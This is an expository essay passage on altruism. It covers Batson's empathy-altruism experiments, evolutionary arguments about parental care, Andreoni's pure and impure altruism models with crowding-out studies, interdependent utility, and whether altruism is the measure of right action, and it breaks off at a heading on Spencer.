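The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy produces an ultimate desire to help the person who arouses it. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings directed at another person in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes these from personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety for oneself.

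Psychologists agree fairly widely that people who feel more empathy help more, but egoism can explain that too. If empathy is unpleasant, people may help just to make the feeling stop. Batson calls this explanation *aversive-arousal reduction*. Researchers can test it by giving people the chance to leave, which is usually an easier way to stop an unpleasant experience than helping. Leaving does nothing for the person in need, so it should not tempt someone whose ultimate aim is to help.

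In a 1981 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, Batson and his colleagues told students that they would watch another student, Elaine, work under unpleasant conditions. The students saw Elaine attempt a task while apparently receiving electric shocks at random intervals. They thought they were watching her on closed-circuit television, but she was an actress on a recording. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the observer whether she was willing.

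Earlier work had suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so to vary empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her answers closely matched their own from some weeks before, and for the others, her answers were very different. To vary the ease of escape, the experimenters told some students that if they declined, they could go, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials.

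Both hypotheses predict that students with little empathy will help mainly when they cannot easily leave. They differ on students with a lot of empathy who can easily leave.

| Empathy | Escape | Expected helping if the aim is to relieve one's own distress | Expected helping if empathy produces altruism | Students who offered to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
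| Low | Difficult | High | High | 64% |
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Difficult | High | High | 82% |

The third row matters most, and it clearly favours altruism. Each group had only eleven students, so the gap between 91% and 82% is one person, but the gap between 18% and 91% is eight. Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with a different way of varying escape and a different kind of need.

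This pattern did not hold in one study, where the researchers told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported considerable empathy helped less when they could easily leave. The researchers had expected this, and it is compatible with their hypothesis, because a person can have an ultimate desire to help and a stronger desire to avoid pain. But we cannot predict from the hypothesis alone how much empathic people will help, because that depends on what they must give up or endure, as it did in the dictator game.

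### Distress, guilt and merging

The escape experiments depend on students expecting to feel better if they left. Those who felt a lot of empathy may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine, as someone would after walking away from her own mother in distress. Even a purely selfish student would then have helped, because leaving would not have relieved the distress. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily subjects thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Empathic subjects still helped when they expected to forget easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on altruism therefore concludes that altruism explains behaviour in such situations better than relief of distress does. That seems right, though only for the mild needs and moderate costs that a laboratory can arrange.

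People might also help because they fear disapproval, and empathy might increase that fear if they think others will blame them more for ignoring someone so pitiable. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from a lonely first-year student they called Janet Arnold. They asked some readers to imagine how she felt, and others to focus objectively on how she got her message across. Readers were then unexpectedly given a chance to spend time with her. In one condition, the notes came in a sealed envelope, the questionnaires were anonymous, and Janet would never learn that anyone had declined to meet her. In the other, both Janet and the experimenter would know if a reader declined. Readers who had imagined her feelings offered more time than the objective readers in both conditions, so fear of disapproval cannot be the whole explanation.

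People might also help to avoid guilt, which they can feel even if no one else knows they refused. To test this, Batson gave subjects an excuse not to help by leading them to believe that few others had volunteered. People who mainly want to avoid guilt should take the excuse, but the empathic subjects still helped. He also tested whether they helped for the satisfaction of having done so. Their mood depended on whether the other person still needed help, not on whether they had provided it themselves, which is hard to explain if they were seeking that satisfaction.

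In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection to the hypothesis, arguing that people help because they feel at one with the other person, and that empathy itself does not cause the helping. To measure this feeling of oneness, they asked subjects to choose among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. They reasoned that a helper who no longer distinguishes herself from the person she helps is really helping herself. The Elaine experiment looks vulnerable to this objection because it raised empathy by making Elaine resemble the student.

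Resembling someone is different from being her. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself, even if she will hardly resemble herself at seventy. If she gives the money to a friend who is like her in every way, she benefits someone else. Overlapping circles may measure closeness or similarity, but they are poor evidence that a student believes she and Elaine are one person. Nor would that belief explain the result, because a student who thought she was Elaine would expect to receive the shocks in either chair and would have no reason to swap places.

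Cialdini's remaining claim is that the feeling of oneness, however it is interpreted, causes the helping. Batson and colleagues replied that the studies had methodological problems. When they ran two experiments without those problems, empathy again made a clear difference to helping. A preregistered online study of 680 participants by William McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018 also found that empathy increases helping. Its sample size matters because most earlier samples were small, but the study confirms only that empathic people help more, which egoists had already tried to explain.

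Batson concludes that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, can account for all the results. The claim about combinations is ambitious because he tested altruism against one egoistic explanation at a time. A student who can leave freely may still help to avoid guilt, and one with a good excuse not to help may still help to stop feeling upset. This defence of egoism, however, has to assume that whenever an experiment removes one selfish motive, another takes over and keeps helping at about the same level. That is possible, but it makes egoism look more and more like a theory that its defenders adjust after each result.

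### An argument from parental care

Sober and Wilson tried to avoid these difficulties by asking what sort of motives natural selection would have produced. They chose parental care as their example because it matters so much to reproduction, and they argued against hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. When a hedonistic parent believes that her child is in distress, the belief causes her pain, she believes that helping is the best way to end the pain, and so she wants to help. A parent who also has an ultimate desire for the child's welfare can want to help because she believes the child is in distress, without first feeling pain and looking for a way to end it.

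Sober and Wilson compare a parent who has an altruistic desire to help her child with a hedonistic parent, who helps only to relieve the pain she feels at the child's distress. They find no reason to think that the genes for either design were less available to selection, or that either would use more energy. But they think that a parent with an altruistic desire would be more reliable. A hedonistic parent may feel too little pain at her child's distress, or none, or may decide that a walk would relieve her pain better than helping would. If selection favours reliable care, it should have favoured parents with some altruistic desires, either alone or alongside hedonistic ones.

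The philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder were not convinced by Sober and Wilson's argument. Natural selection does not always provide a backup; people have only one liver, for example. Natural selection also often works through feelings. People run from danger because they are afraid, and the fear is usually strong enough. Most importantly, a direct desire can be weak. Suppose that each of three steps in the hedonistic chain works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The parent then helps about 86% of the time. A parent whose direct desire outweighs her competing desires only 80% of the time is less reliable, even though fewer steps can fail. Sober and Wilson have no estimate of how strong these desires are, so their argument shows how altruistic motives could have evolved but not that they did.

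Even if the argument worked, it would establish only psychological altruism. As biologists count, a parent who raises more young bears no net cost.

### What is still unsettled

Batson's experiments are strong evidence against the egoistic explanations he tested, but he did not test fear of God. A sealed envelope hides a student's decision from the experimenter, but many people believe that an omniscient being would know and might punish them, perhaps more severely for ignoring someone they had pitied. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on altruism suggests this alternative and notes that nobody has systematically explored it.

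Some explanations of helping are neither egoistic nor altruistic. A student might take Elaine's place because she thinks it is fair to share the shocks, and her ultimate aim might be fairness rather than Elaine's welfare. Batson calls this *principlism*, and admits that he knows of no clear evidence for or against it. Many other rules could play the same role, including social norms that nobody would call moral. Some help may not come from an ultimate desire. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argue that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has been rewarded in the past, or because they have evolved to respond that way. Batson did not design any of his experiments to exclude these possibilities.

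Studies of young children don't settle the question either. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-olds will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, without being asked or rewarded. They seem too young to be managing their reputations, but adults may have rewarded them for similar help before. In a reply on the National Humanities Center website (2009), Batson says that much of the help given by children and other primates probably does not come from empathy and may not be altruistic, though he does not claim that empathy is the only source of altruism.

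Clavien and Chapuisat question the dispute's basic assumption that an action comes from a single causal chain starting with one primary motive. They think this view of the mind may be out of date. If several processes contribute to an act at once, it may have no single ultimate motive for an experiment to discover.

The behavioural definition doesn't require us to know the woman's motive, as long as we measure her cost in money. The envelope costs her fifty euros whether she wanted to help the stranger, ease her conscience or obey a rule. But suppose peace of mind is one of the foreseeable benefits that Clavien and Chapuisat's version counts against an act, and the egoist is right that she gave the money because she expected enough peace of mind to make the gift worthwhile. Then she had no net cost, and her gift was not behaviourally altruistic. To keep the definition independent of the dispute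 about motives, we have to measure the cost in payoff, before adding any concern for the stranger or any pleasure in helping him.

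## Pure and impure altruism

Economists who study charity separate a donor's concern for the recipient from her pleasure in helping, and they call her altruism "pure" if the pleasure does not motivate her. Other writers use the word differently, and a person can be a pure altruist in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of "pure"

In the first sense, an act is purely altruistic if it is motivated only by concern for others, as psychological altruism requires. In the economists' sense, a pure altruist cares how much help the recipient gets but not who provides it, and she can also care about her own consumption. In the third and most demanding sense, a pure altruist is a *selfless agent*, which gives its own payoff no weight.

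Suppose the woman with the envelope wants the stranger to be able to pay his rent, and would have been just as pleased if his sister had paid it. She gives fifty euros rather than five hundred because she is saving for a holiday. She is a pure altruist in the economists' sense, but she is clearly not selfless, because she keeps money for her own enjoyment. Her motive for giving may still be unmixed, since the holiday explains only why she didn't give more.

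Suppose a man cannot sleep for thinking about the hungry children in his town. He pays for their school meals, but would sleep just as well if the council paid. Economists would call him a pure altruist too, because he cares only that the children are fed, not that he is the one feeding them. But if all he ultimately wants is sleep, he is a psychological egoist. A monk might be the reverse of the woman with the envelope. He is selfless, because he has lost all interest in his own comfort and gives his own payoff no weight. But he gives partly for the warm glow, since he wants the beggar's bread to come from his own hands and is disappointed to find that someone has already fed the man.

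Economists mostly accept that "pure" in their sense implies little about ultimate motives. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, uses "felicity", which is much the same thing as payoff, for the part of a person's utility that comes from goods that benefit him directly, such as food, shelter and education. He leaves freedom from guilt out of felicity, because otherwise many gifts that economists want to call altruistic would count as purchases of a clear conscience. Whether people give from guilt, sympathy or duty to God then makes no difference to the model.

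### Andreoni's model

The economist James Andreoni gave the distinction between pure and impure altruism its standard form in two papers, the second of which is *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). A donor's utility, the number that ranks outcomes from her point of view, can depend on three things:

U(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that the charity receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. Her gift appears twice, because it is also part of G. A pure altruist's utility depends only on x and G. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* lists two other types: the egoistic giver, who cares about x and g but not about the total, and the impure altruist, who cares about all three.

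"Warm glow" is Andreoni's name for whatever makes g matter in its own right. The name is deliberately a little mocking. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, call it something of a black box, which could contain sympathy, guilt, obedience to a norm or a wish for approval. In the model, these all have the same effect of making a dollar the donor gives worth more to her than a dollar somebody else gives.

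This difference gives economists a way to test for pure altruism. Suppose a woman has $100, other people have given a charity $20, and she wants the charity to have as much as she spends on herself. The total is $120, so she gives $40, which leaves her and the charity with $60 each. The government then taxes her $10 and passes the money to the charity. She now has $90 and the charity has $30 before she gives anything. The total is still $120, so she gives $30 to split it equally. Her gift has fallen by the amount of the tax, and the charity still ends up with $60.

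The same reasoning works for any pure altruist. Her choice depends only on the sum of her own income and what others give, and a tax that pays for a grant moves money from one part of that sum to the other. Economists say the grant *crowds out* her gift completely. This requires her gift to have been at least as large as the tax. If she had been giving only 6 dollars, she could have cut her gift by no more than 6, and the charity would have gained 4. It also requires the grant to be funded by taxing her. If a foundation gave the charity 10 dollars without taking anything from her, the sum would rise to 130, she would want 65 on each side, and her gift would fall by only 5.

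An impure altruist reacts less strongly to the tax, because it takes away some of her warm glow. Suppose her utility is

U = 0.5 ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before. She also puts half the total weight on the charity, but a fifth of that half attaches to her own gift. With the same starting figures she gives 42.69 dollars before the tax and 34.77 after it. The grant crowds out 7.92 dollars of her gift, and the charity ends up 2.08 dollars better off.

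When there are many possible donors, the model of pure altruism predicts that nearly everyone will leave the giving to the few who want it most, because each gift makes the next one less necessary. Andreoni and Payne call this one of the model's absurd conclusions. In fact, most American households give something, and giving averages nearly 2% of income.

### What the early experiments could not show

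In 1998, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok ran one of the first laboratory tests, using two versions of the dictator game. The dictator started with 18 dollars and the recipient with 2 in one version, and they started with 15 and 5 in the other. The second version is equivalent to taxing the dictator three dollars and giving the money to the recipient, so pure altruists should give three dollars less in it. On average, dictators reduced their giving by about 74 cents for each dollar transferred, and Bolton and Katok concluded that people are impure altruists.

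Estimates from other experiments vary widely. Andreoni found 71.5% crowding out in 1993, and two later teams that repeated his experiment found complete crowding out in at least some comparisons. Catherine Eckel and her colleagues found either no crowding out or complete crowding out, depending on how they described the tax to their subjects.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) argues that a single measurement of crowding out cannot identify people's preferences. When a charity has very little money, an impure altruist gives mainly because the money is badly needed, so she behaves much like a pure altruist. When the charity has plenty, she has less reason to give because of need, but she still gets a warm glow from giving. Crowding out should therefore decrease as other people give more.

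A figure of 80%, for example, fits many kinds of donor. It fits someone who cares four times as much about the total as about her own gift, if others have given 10 dollars and she has 40. It also fits a man who doesn't care about the charity's total at all, but always gives away 80% of his income because it makes him feel virtuous. If the government taxes him one dollar, he gives 80 cents less. Bolton and Katok had good evidence against pure altruism, but their result did not show that their subjects were altruistic.

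### Books for children after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues therefore measured crowding out at two levels of support. They needed a charity whose total income they controlled, so they created one for each participant. Working with the American Red Cross in south-western Pennsylvania, they paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged between one and twelve, whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. A foundation would give a fixed sum for books for that child, and the student could add to it, but nobody else would give the child books.

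Each student made six decisions, with different amounts for the foundation and the student, and the experimenters carried out one of them, chosen at random. Decisions were anonymous. One student in each session monitored the procedure and went with an experimenter to post the cheques.

The main test used two pairs of decisions. In the first pair, the foundation's gift rose from 4 to 10 dollars while the student's money fell from 46 to 40. In the second, the gift rose from 28 to 34 dollars while the student's money again fell from 46 to 40. The change within each pair works like a six-dollar tax on the student that pays for books.

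The students gave 20.82 dollars on average. When the foundation was giving little, the shift crowded out 94 cents in the dollar, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out. When it was giving a lot, the figure was 77 cents, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could reject complete crowding out. Correcting for students who gave nothing or everything raised the figures to 97 and 82 cents. An experimenter who had made only the first comparison would have concluded that the students were pure altruists, which the second comparison contradicts.

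The evidence for the decrease is weaker. In a joint estimate, the decrease was 18 percentage points (p = 0.07), which means that if there were no real decrease, chance alone would produce one at least this large about 7% of the time. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues call this statistically significant, but many researchers would want a p-value below 0.05. The result was clearer in a related comparison, where the foundation gave more and the student's money stayed the same. Students also cut their gifts by less at the higher level of support (p = 0.013).

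Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then fitted a utility function like the one above, with logarithms of x, G and g. For the group as a whole, the weight on the total was 0.594 and the weight on the student's own gift was 0.021, so warm glow made up only about 3% of the students' concern for giving. They classified 37 of the 85 students as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as giving only for the warm glow.

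The individual labels are less certain than the group estimate because each rests on only six decisions, too few to easily separate a weak warm glow from none. The choice of cause probably also favoured altruism. As Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge, people who give to their old university may have quite different motives from people who buy books for a child who has just lost everything in a fire.

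The 37 pure altruists were also not selfless, since they kept some money for themselves. Five students behaved most like selfless agents, giving away everything in all six decisions. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could not estimate their preferences, because someone who always gives the maximum never reveals how much more she would have given. Giving away all of a 40-dollar windfall also does not show that someone would give away her savings.

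### Gifts that change nothing

Another way to detect warm glow is to ensure that a gift doesn't change how much the charity receives. Andreoni and Payne describe an experiment by Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman in which the experimenter reduced his own donation by a dollar for every dollar the subject gave. A pure altruist would have kept the money, but 57% of subjects gave some of it away. In a similar experiment by Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos, a charity received 15 pounds in any case, and people worked harder when their effort determined how much of that sum counted as their own gift.

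Some of Crumpler and Grossman's subjects may have misunderstood the arrangement, or may have given because they thought the experimenter expected it. Only the misunderstanding would count against warm glow, since warm glow can include wanting to meet an expectation. Warm glow may also be common but weak, which would help reconcile this result with the experiment with the books. Among the 78 students whose preferences Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could estimate, 41 put at least some weight on their own gift, though most of them put more on the total.

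A pure altruist should also not mind being forced to give. As Özgür Evren and Stefania Minardi point out, she cares only about who ends up with what, so free and compulsory giving are equally good if the result is the same. In the example above, the woman ends with 60 dollars on each side with or without the tax. In 2007, William Harbaugh and his colleagues paid subjects 100 dollars and sent some of it to charity, sometimes by compulsion and sometimes only if the subject agreed. Brain activity suggested that subjects felt more pleasure when they had a choice, as the warm-glow theory predicts. But subjects also liked larger compulsory donations better than smaller ones, which suggests that they cared about what the charity received.

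The two motives may not be separate. Andreoni and Payne cite experiments by James Konow in which people felt better about gifts that met a greater need or went to someone more deserving. If a donor's warm glow depends on how much good she thinks she is doing, a formula that simply adds it to her concern for the recipient is at best an approximation.

### Weighing one person's payoff against another's

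Andreoni's three-part utility suits charities, where many people pay for the same thing. For two people, we can use a simpler formula without any warm glow:

U₁ = s·v₁ + w·v₂

Here v₁ is the first person's payoff, v₂ is the other person's, and s and w are the weights she puts on them. Povey models altruism similarly, as a weighted sum of a person's own felicity and other people's. An egoist has s = 1 and w = 0, someone who weighs both people equally has s = w = 1, and a selfless agent has s = 0 and w = 1. With more people, there is one weight for each. Increasing w cannot turn a person with s = 1 into a selfless agent, because she will always prefer more for herself if the other person's payoff stays the same.

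Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, call a person an altruist if her utility always rises when anyone else gets more resources, so any positive w is enough. Someone who would give up one cent, but not two, to save a stranger a thousand euros qualifies. A person with a negative w is spiteful and will pay to make others worse off.

If payoffs are sums of money, the formula predicts that people in the dictator game will either keep everything or give everything away, as the learning agent did. Fehr and Schmidt report that real dictators give away between 10% and 25% on average, and that the most common choices are half and nothing. The formula fits better if each extra unit of money adds less to a person's payoff than the one before. If payoffs are the logarithms of the money, the dictator gives away a share of w/(s + w). Someone with s = 1 and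 w = 1/4 then gives two units out of ten, the equal weigher gives five, and the selfless agent still gives all ten.

An equal split is still ambiguous evidence of altruism, because people who dislike inequality may share with a poorer recipient without wanting others to have more in general. The difference shows when the recipient is already richer than the giver. An altruist still counts a further gain to the recipient as good, while someone who dislikes inequality may count it as bad.

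Economists sometimes call even a selfless agent self-interested because it maximises its own utility. Jonathan Seglow, in the handbook chapter *Altruism* (2009), applies the term to a "perfectly altruistic" person who gains utility only from seeing others reach their goals. This usage is harmless if "self-interested" just means consistent. Andreoni and Miller (2002) use the term in roughly that way in *Giving According to GARP*, where they ask whether unselfish choices fit a well-behaved ordering of preferences. But the term, like the learning agent's reward, does not show whose good the agent is pursuing.

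### Caring about another person's utility

So far, each person has cared about the other's payoff: her food, money or health. But someone who loves his wife may want her to be happy in every way, including the happiness she gets from seeing him do well. Suppose each person's utility depends on the other's whole utility:

U₁ = v₁ + aU₂

U₂ = v₂ + bU₁

where a and b show how much each person cares about the other. These definitions look circular, because each refers to the other, but we can solve them. Putting the second equation into the first gives

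U₁ = v₁ + a·v₂ + ab·U₁

and therefore, if ab is less than 1,

U₁ = (v₁ + a·v₂)/(1 − ab)

If the payoffs are 10 and 4, and a and b are both 0.5, the first person's utility is (10 + 2)/0.75 = 16 and the second person's is (4 + 5)/0.75 = 12. These values are consistent, since 16 is 10 plus half of 12, and 12 is 4 plus half of 16.

The utilities exceed the payoffs because each person gains from the other's happiness at his good fortune. The first person starts with 12, his own 10 plus half of his wife's 4. He then gains a quarter of 12 because she is glad that he is doing well and he is glad that she is glad, then a quarter of that gain, and so on, for a total that approaches 16. A commenter on *Taking into account another's preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to the reflections in a pair of mirrors. With a and b at 0.9, the same payoffs give utilities of about 72 and 68,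 and they grow without limit as ab approaches 1.

These large numbers don't change what the couple choose. Dividing by 1 − ab changes the scale of the first person's utility but not the order in which he ranks outcomes, so he still chooses whatever makes v₁ + a·v₂ largest, as if he cared about his wife's payoff with weight a. How much she cares about him has no effect on his choices. Her feelings would matter if there were a third person. If he cares about his wife's utility and she cares about her brother's, he has a reason to help the brother, even if he has no feeling for him.

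*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when equations like these give each person a unique utility for every way of dividing the goods. For two people who wish each other well, the condition is that ab is less than 1. In larger groups, it is enough that the weights each person puts on other people's utilities add up to less than 1.

When people care too much, the equations no longer describe two people who want good things for each other. If a and b are both 2, the same payoffs of 10 and 4 give utilities of −6 and −8, and raising either payoff makes both people worse off.

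If two people each care only about the other's utility, then U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁. Any equal utilities satisfy both equations, whether five each or minus a hundred each. The equations don't include payoffs, so no meal, holiday or illness makes any difference, and nothing determines what either person wants.

Seglow thinks a world of perfect altruists is logically impossible, because everyone would be concerned only with other people's preferences and nobody would have any of their own. His example is two altruists who each insist that the other take the last seat on a bus. But each passenger wants the other to be comfortable, and sitting is more comfortable than standing regardless of what either wants for the other. The impossibility arises only if altruists care only about preferences or utilities. Selfless agents who care about each other's payoffs, such as comfort, have definite aims,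 though they may still leave the seat empty.

### The wasteful gift

Selfless agents can cause worse outcomes than a wasted seat. Suppose each of two people can give the other a present that lowers the giver's payoff by 3 and raises the recipient's by only 1. The table shows the first person's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second keeps | Second gives |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps** | 0, 0 | 1, −3 |
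| **First gives** | −3, 1 | −2, −2 |

Two egoists keep what they have and end with a payoff of 0 each. A selfless agent considers only the other's payoff, which its gift raises by 1 whatever the other does. Two selfless agents therefore both give and end with −2 each.

They fail by their own standard as well as by the egoists', because each wants the other to do well and the other ends up at −2 instead of 0. Both would gladly sign an agreement not to give, but without one, each does better for the other by giving. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose what is best by their own standard and get a result that both consider worse, except that here each is trying to benefit the other. In 1991, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn called this kind of situation the *altruist's dilemma*.

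The example also shows that a selfless agent can lose by its own measure. It gains by giving a present, because the other's payoff rises by 1 and it does not care that its own falls by 3. It loses when the other gives it a present, because that lowers the other's payoff by 3.

Seglow describes a domestic version, based on work by the economist Kenneth Corts. A husband and wife each give up something valuable to buy the other a present, and each present is worth less to the recipient than the sacrifice was to the giver. Seglow adds that the pleasure of giving also counts. If each spouse gets a warm glow worth 2.5 from giving, they end half a unit ahead and the exchange was worthwhile. Spouses who were pure altruists in the economists' sense would not get this compensation.

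Someone who gives equal weight to both people avoids the waste, because she keeps the present when giving it means she loses 3 and the other person gains 1. A person who puts weight s on herself and w on the other gives this present only if w is more than three times s. If the giver instead lost 1 and the recipient gained 3, two equal weighers would both give and end at 2 each, as would two selfless agents, while two egoists would stay at 0. The selfless agent gives in both situations because it ignores its own loss, which it would have to consider to distinguish a useful present from a wasteful one.

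People who weigh others' welfare equally with their own can still fail to coordinate. If the last seat on the bus is worth the same to both passengers, neither minds who takes it, and each may wait for the other to sit down. Corts found that people who are only partly altruistic can also fail to reach the highest total welfare. Povey argues, from a model in which people punish one another in turn, that too much altruism harms a group for quite general reasons. One plausible reason is that people who care a great deal about a wrongdoer will be reluctant to punish him, and he may expect that reluctance.

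## Whether altruistic action is the measure of right action

Two selfless agents can harm each other with wasteful gifts, yet some philosophers have thought people ought to be selfless. Many more have thought concern for others is at least the core of morality. If either group is right, we could judge conduct largely by how altruistic it is.

### Living for others

Comte, who coined the word "altruism", thought altruism was everyone's duty. In his *Catechism of Positivism* (1852), he wrote that we are born with obligations of every kind to our predecessors, our successors and our contemporaries, and that these grow for years before we can do anyone a service in return. He summed up human morality as "to live for others". He rejected individual rights because he thought they rested on individualism.

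The philosopher James Fieser defines *ethical altruism* as the view that an action is morally right if its consequences are more favourable than unfavourable to everyone except the agent. EBSCO's *Consequentialism (ethics)* lists it with utilitarianism and ethical egoism as a type of consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Ethical egoists count only the results for the agent, ethical altruists count only the results for everyone else, and utilitarians count the results for everyone. Utilitarians also value benefits of the same size equally, whoever receives them, as SMU's *Kinds of Ethical Theories* explains.

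Suppose a woman has a free weekend and her neighbour is moving house. She can rest, help him on Saturday, or help him both days, though she knows a second day of lifting will hurt her back.

| Her choice | Her payoff | Neighbour's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Help on Saturday | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Help on both days | −5 | 10 | 5 |

An ethical egoist would tell her to rest, and a utilitarian would tell her to help only on Saturday. An ethical altruist who wanted the best results for others would tell her to help on both days, because the neighbour gains two more units and the eleven units she loses by coming back on Sunday don't count.

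Fieser's formula is less demanding as he words it. Helping on Saturday alone does the neighbour more good than harm, and so does helping on both days, so both are right and the helper may choose either. Ethical altruism is demanding because it ignores the agent's losses, but it neither requires those losses nor counts them in an act's favour. Helping would be just as right if she enjoyed carrying furniture.

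Spencer thought utilitarianism was very close to pure altruism in practice, because one person's happiness is a tiny part of the general happiness. A utilitarian who counts himself as one among millions gives his own happiness almost no weight. That may be true of a finance minister setting a tax. But the woman's choice affects only two people, including her, so a utilitarian gives her happiness a good deal of weight.

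Suppose helping her neighbour on Sunday would hurt a woman's back. Under ethical altruism, he should consider her pain when deciding whether to accept her help, but she should ignore it when deciding whether to offer. It is hard to see why the same pain should count in his decision and not in hers. Ethical egoism has the opposite problem, since it requires her to consider the pain and him to ignore it. Ethical altruism could still be a useful corrective, because most people give themselves too much weight, and telling them to give themselves none may make them roughly impartial. That would not make it a standard of right action, however, and it would be bad advice for someone who already neglects herself.

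### Morality as concern for others

The philosopher James Rachels made a more modest claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches to altruism quotes him as writing in 2000 that "Moral behavior is, at the most general level, altruistic behavior". He meant behaviour motivated by a desire to promote others' welfare as well as our own. Like psychological altruism, this standard concerns motives and does not require a cost, but it also allows people to care about themselves, so a woman who helps on Saturday and rests on Sunday could meet it.

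Badhwar (1993) writes in *Altruism Versus Self-Interest* that moral philosophers over the past two centuries have typically treated some kind of altruism as identical with moral concern. Thomas Nagel, for example, thinks that prudence and altruism are both built into practical reason, but he regards only altruism as a moral capacity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who claim that ethics must be about others still have to establish that claim.

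Defining altruism broadly enough would make Rachels's claim true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thomas Schramme uses the word for the capacity to take the moral point of view and the disposition to act on it. Moral behaviour is then altruistic by definition, but we can't use altruism to test whether behaviour is moral, because we would have to know that already. The claim is informative only if "altruistic" means something narrower, such as aiming at other people's good.

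Immanuel Kant would have rejected the claim in that narrower sense. He thought conduct has moral worth when a person acts from duty rather than inclination. Someone who visits a sick friend because she is fond of him does the right thing, but by Kant's standard her affection gives the visit no more moral worth than self-interest would. Whether or not one accepts this austere view, some right acts have little to do with anyone's welfare.

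Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will burn the friend's diaries unread. The friend has no family, and nobody else knows the diaries exist. Burning them takes little effort, and the man gives up only the chance to satisfy his curiosity. It is difficult to name anyone who will be better off, but most people would say he ought to do it. Or suppose a witness truthfully tells a court that she saw nothing. She loses nothing by telling the truth, and her evidence may not help either side.

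A defender of Rachels could reply that keeping promises and being honest benefit people in general. Spencer stressed this point. He treated keeping contracts and refraining from violence as a kind of "negative altruism", and observed that shopkeepers whose customers don't pay their bills have to charge other customers more. This explains well why people should pay their bills, but not why the man should burn the diaries. Nobody will ever find out what he did, so breaking his promise would not make anyone less trusting. The defender could say that the dead friend still benefits, but that requires a very broad idea of what counts as a benefit.

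### When kindness is unfair

Concern for others can also lead people to do things that seem wrong. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) studied prosocial lies, which are lies meant to benefit someone else. Participants gave feedback to the writer of a badly written essay. They were more likely to tell prosocial lies if the researchers had led them to feel compassion for the writer, or if they were more compassionate by temperament.

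Such lies are not always wrong, and a few kind words about a bad essay may do no harm. But honest criticism might have helped the writer improve, or the writer might now send the essay to a magazine and get much harsher criticism. Someone who lies out of compassion can therefore fail even as an altruist, because sparing a person's feelings may not benefit them overall.

Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, found that empathy can also make people unfair. In their first experiment, each participant acted as a supervisor and assigned two workers to tasks, one more pleasant than the other. Some supervisors received no message. Others read a note from one worker, "Participant C", about a personal trouble. The researchers asked some of them to stay objective and others to imagine how C felt. Supervisors who had not been encouraged to feel empathy tended to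 choose fairly, while those who had were significantly more likely to favour C.

In the second experiment, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of the participants who had tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

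In the first experiment, even the participants who favoured C agreed that doing so was less fair and less moral than treating the workers impartially. Batson and his team concluded that altruism produced by empathy and the desire to be just are separate motives, which can conflict. The results support this conclusion, but a third of the objective participants also moved Sheri up, so empathy was not the only cause of unfairness.

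Favouring someone is often moral. A mother may give her daughter the last cough sweet, even if another child on the bus has a slightly worse cough. But a nurse with one dose of medicine may not give it to her favourite patient when another needs it more. Batson's participants were in the nurse's position, because they were distributing something that was not theirs among people with claims to it.

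Participants gave up nothing by favouring C or Sheri, so their choices were not altruistic in the behavioural sense. Suppose instead that a man pays an official 500 euros to move his sick niece up the charity's list. He loses 500 euros, his niece benefits, and he expects nothing in return, so his act meets the behavioural definition. But it also wrongs the child who now has to wait longer.

*Informed Altruism and Utilitarianism* (Rosebury, 2021) proposes a standard that might deal with such cases. Under this standard, an action is right if it comes from a sufficiently informed intention to benefit and not harm others. A rescuer who fails can meet it, because it depends on what she intended and knew. The uncle probably doesn't meet it, since he knows that another child will wait longer.

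However, whether the other child is harmed depends on what she was entitled to. If two doctors each ask a hospital to treat their own patient first, whichever succeeds will delay the other's patient, but neither seems to act wrongly. Rosebury accepts that people can all act rightly while doing incompatible things. To distinguish the doctors from the uncle, we need to know that doctors may make a case for their patients and that relatives may not buy places on the list. These are rules of fairness, and they don't follow from an intention to benefit people.

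### Spencer's case against pure altruism

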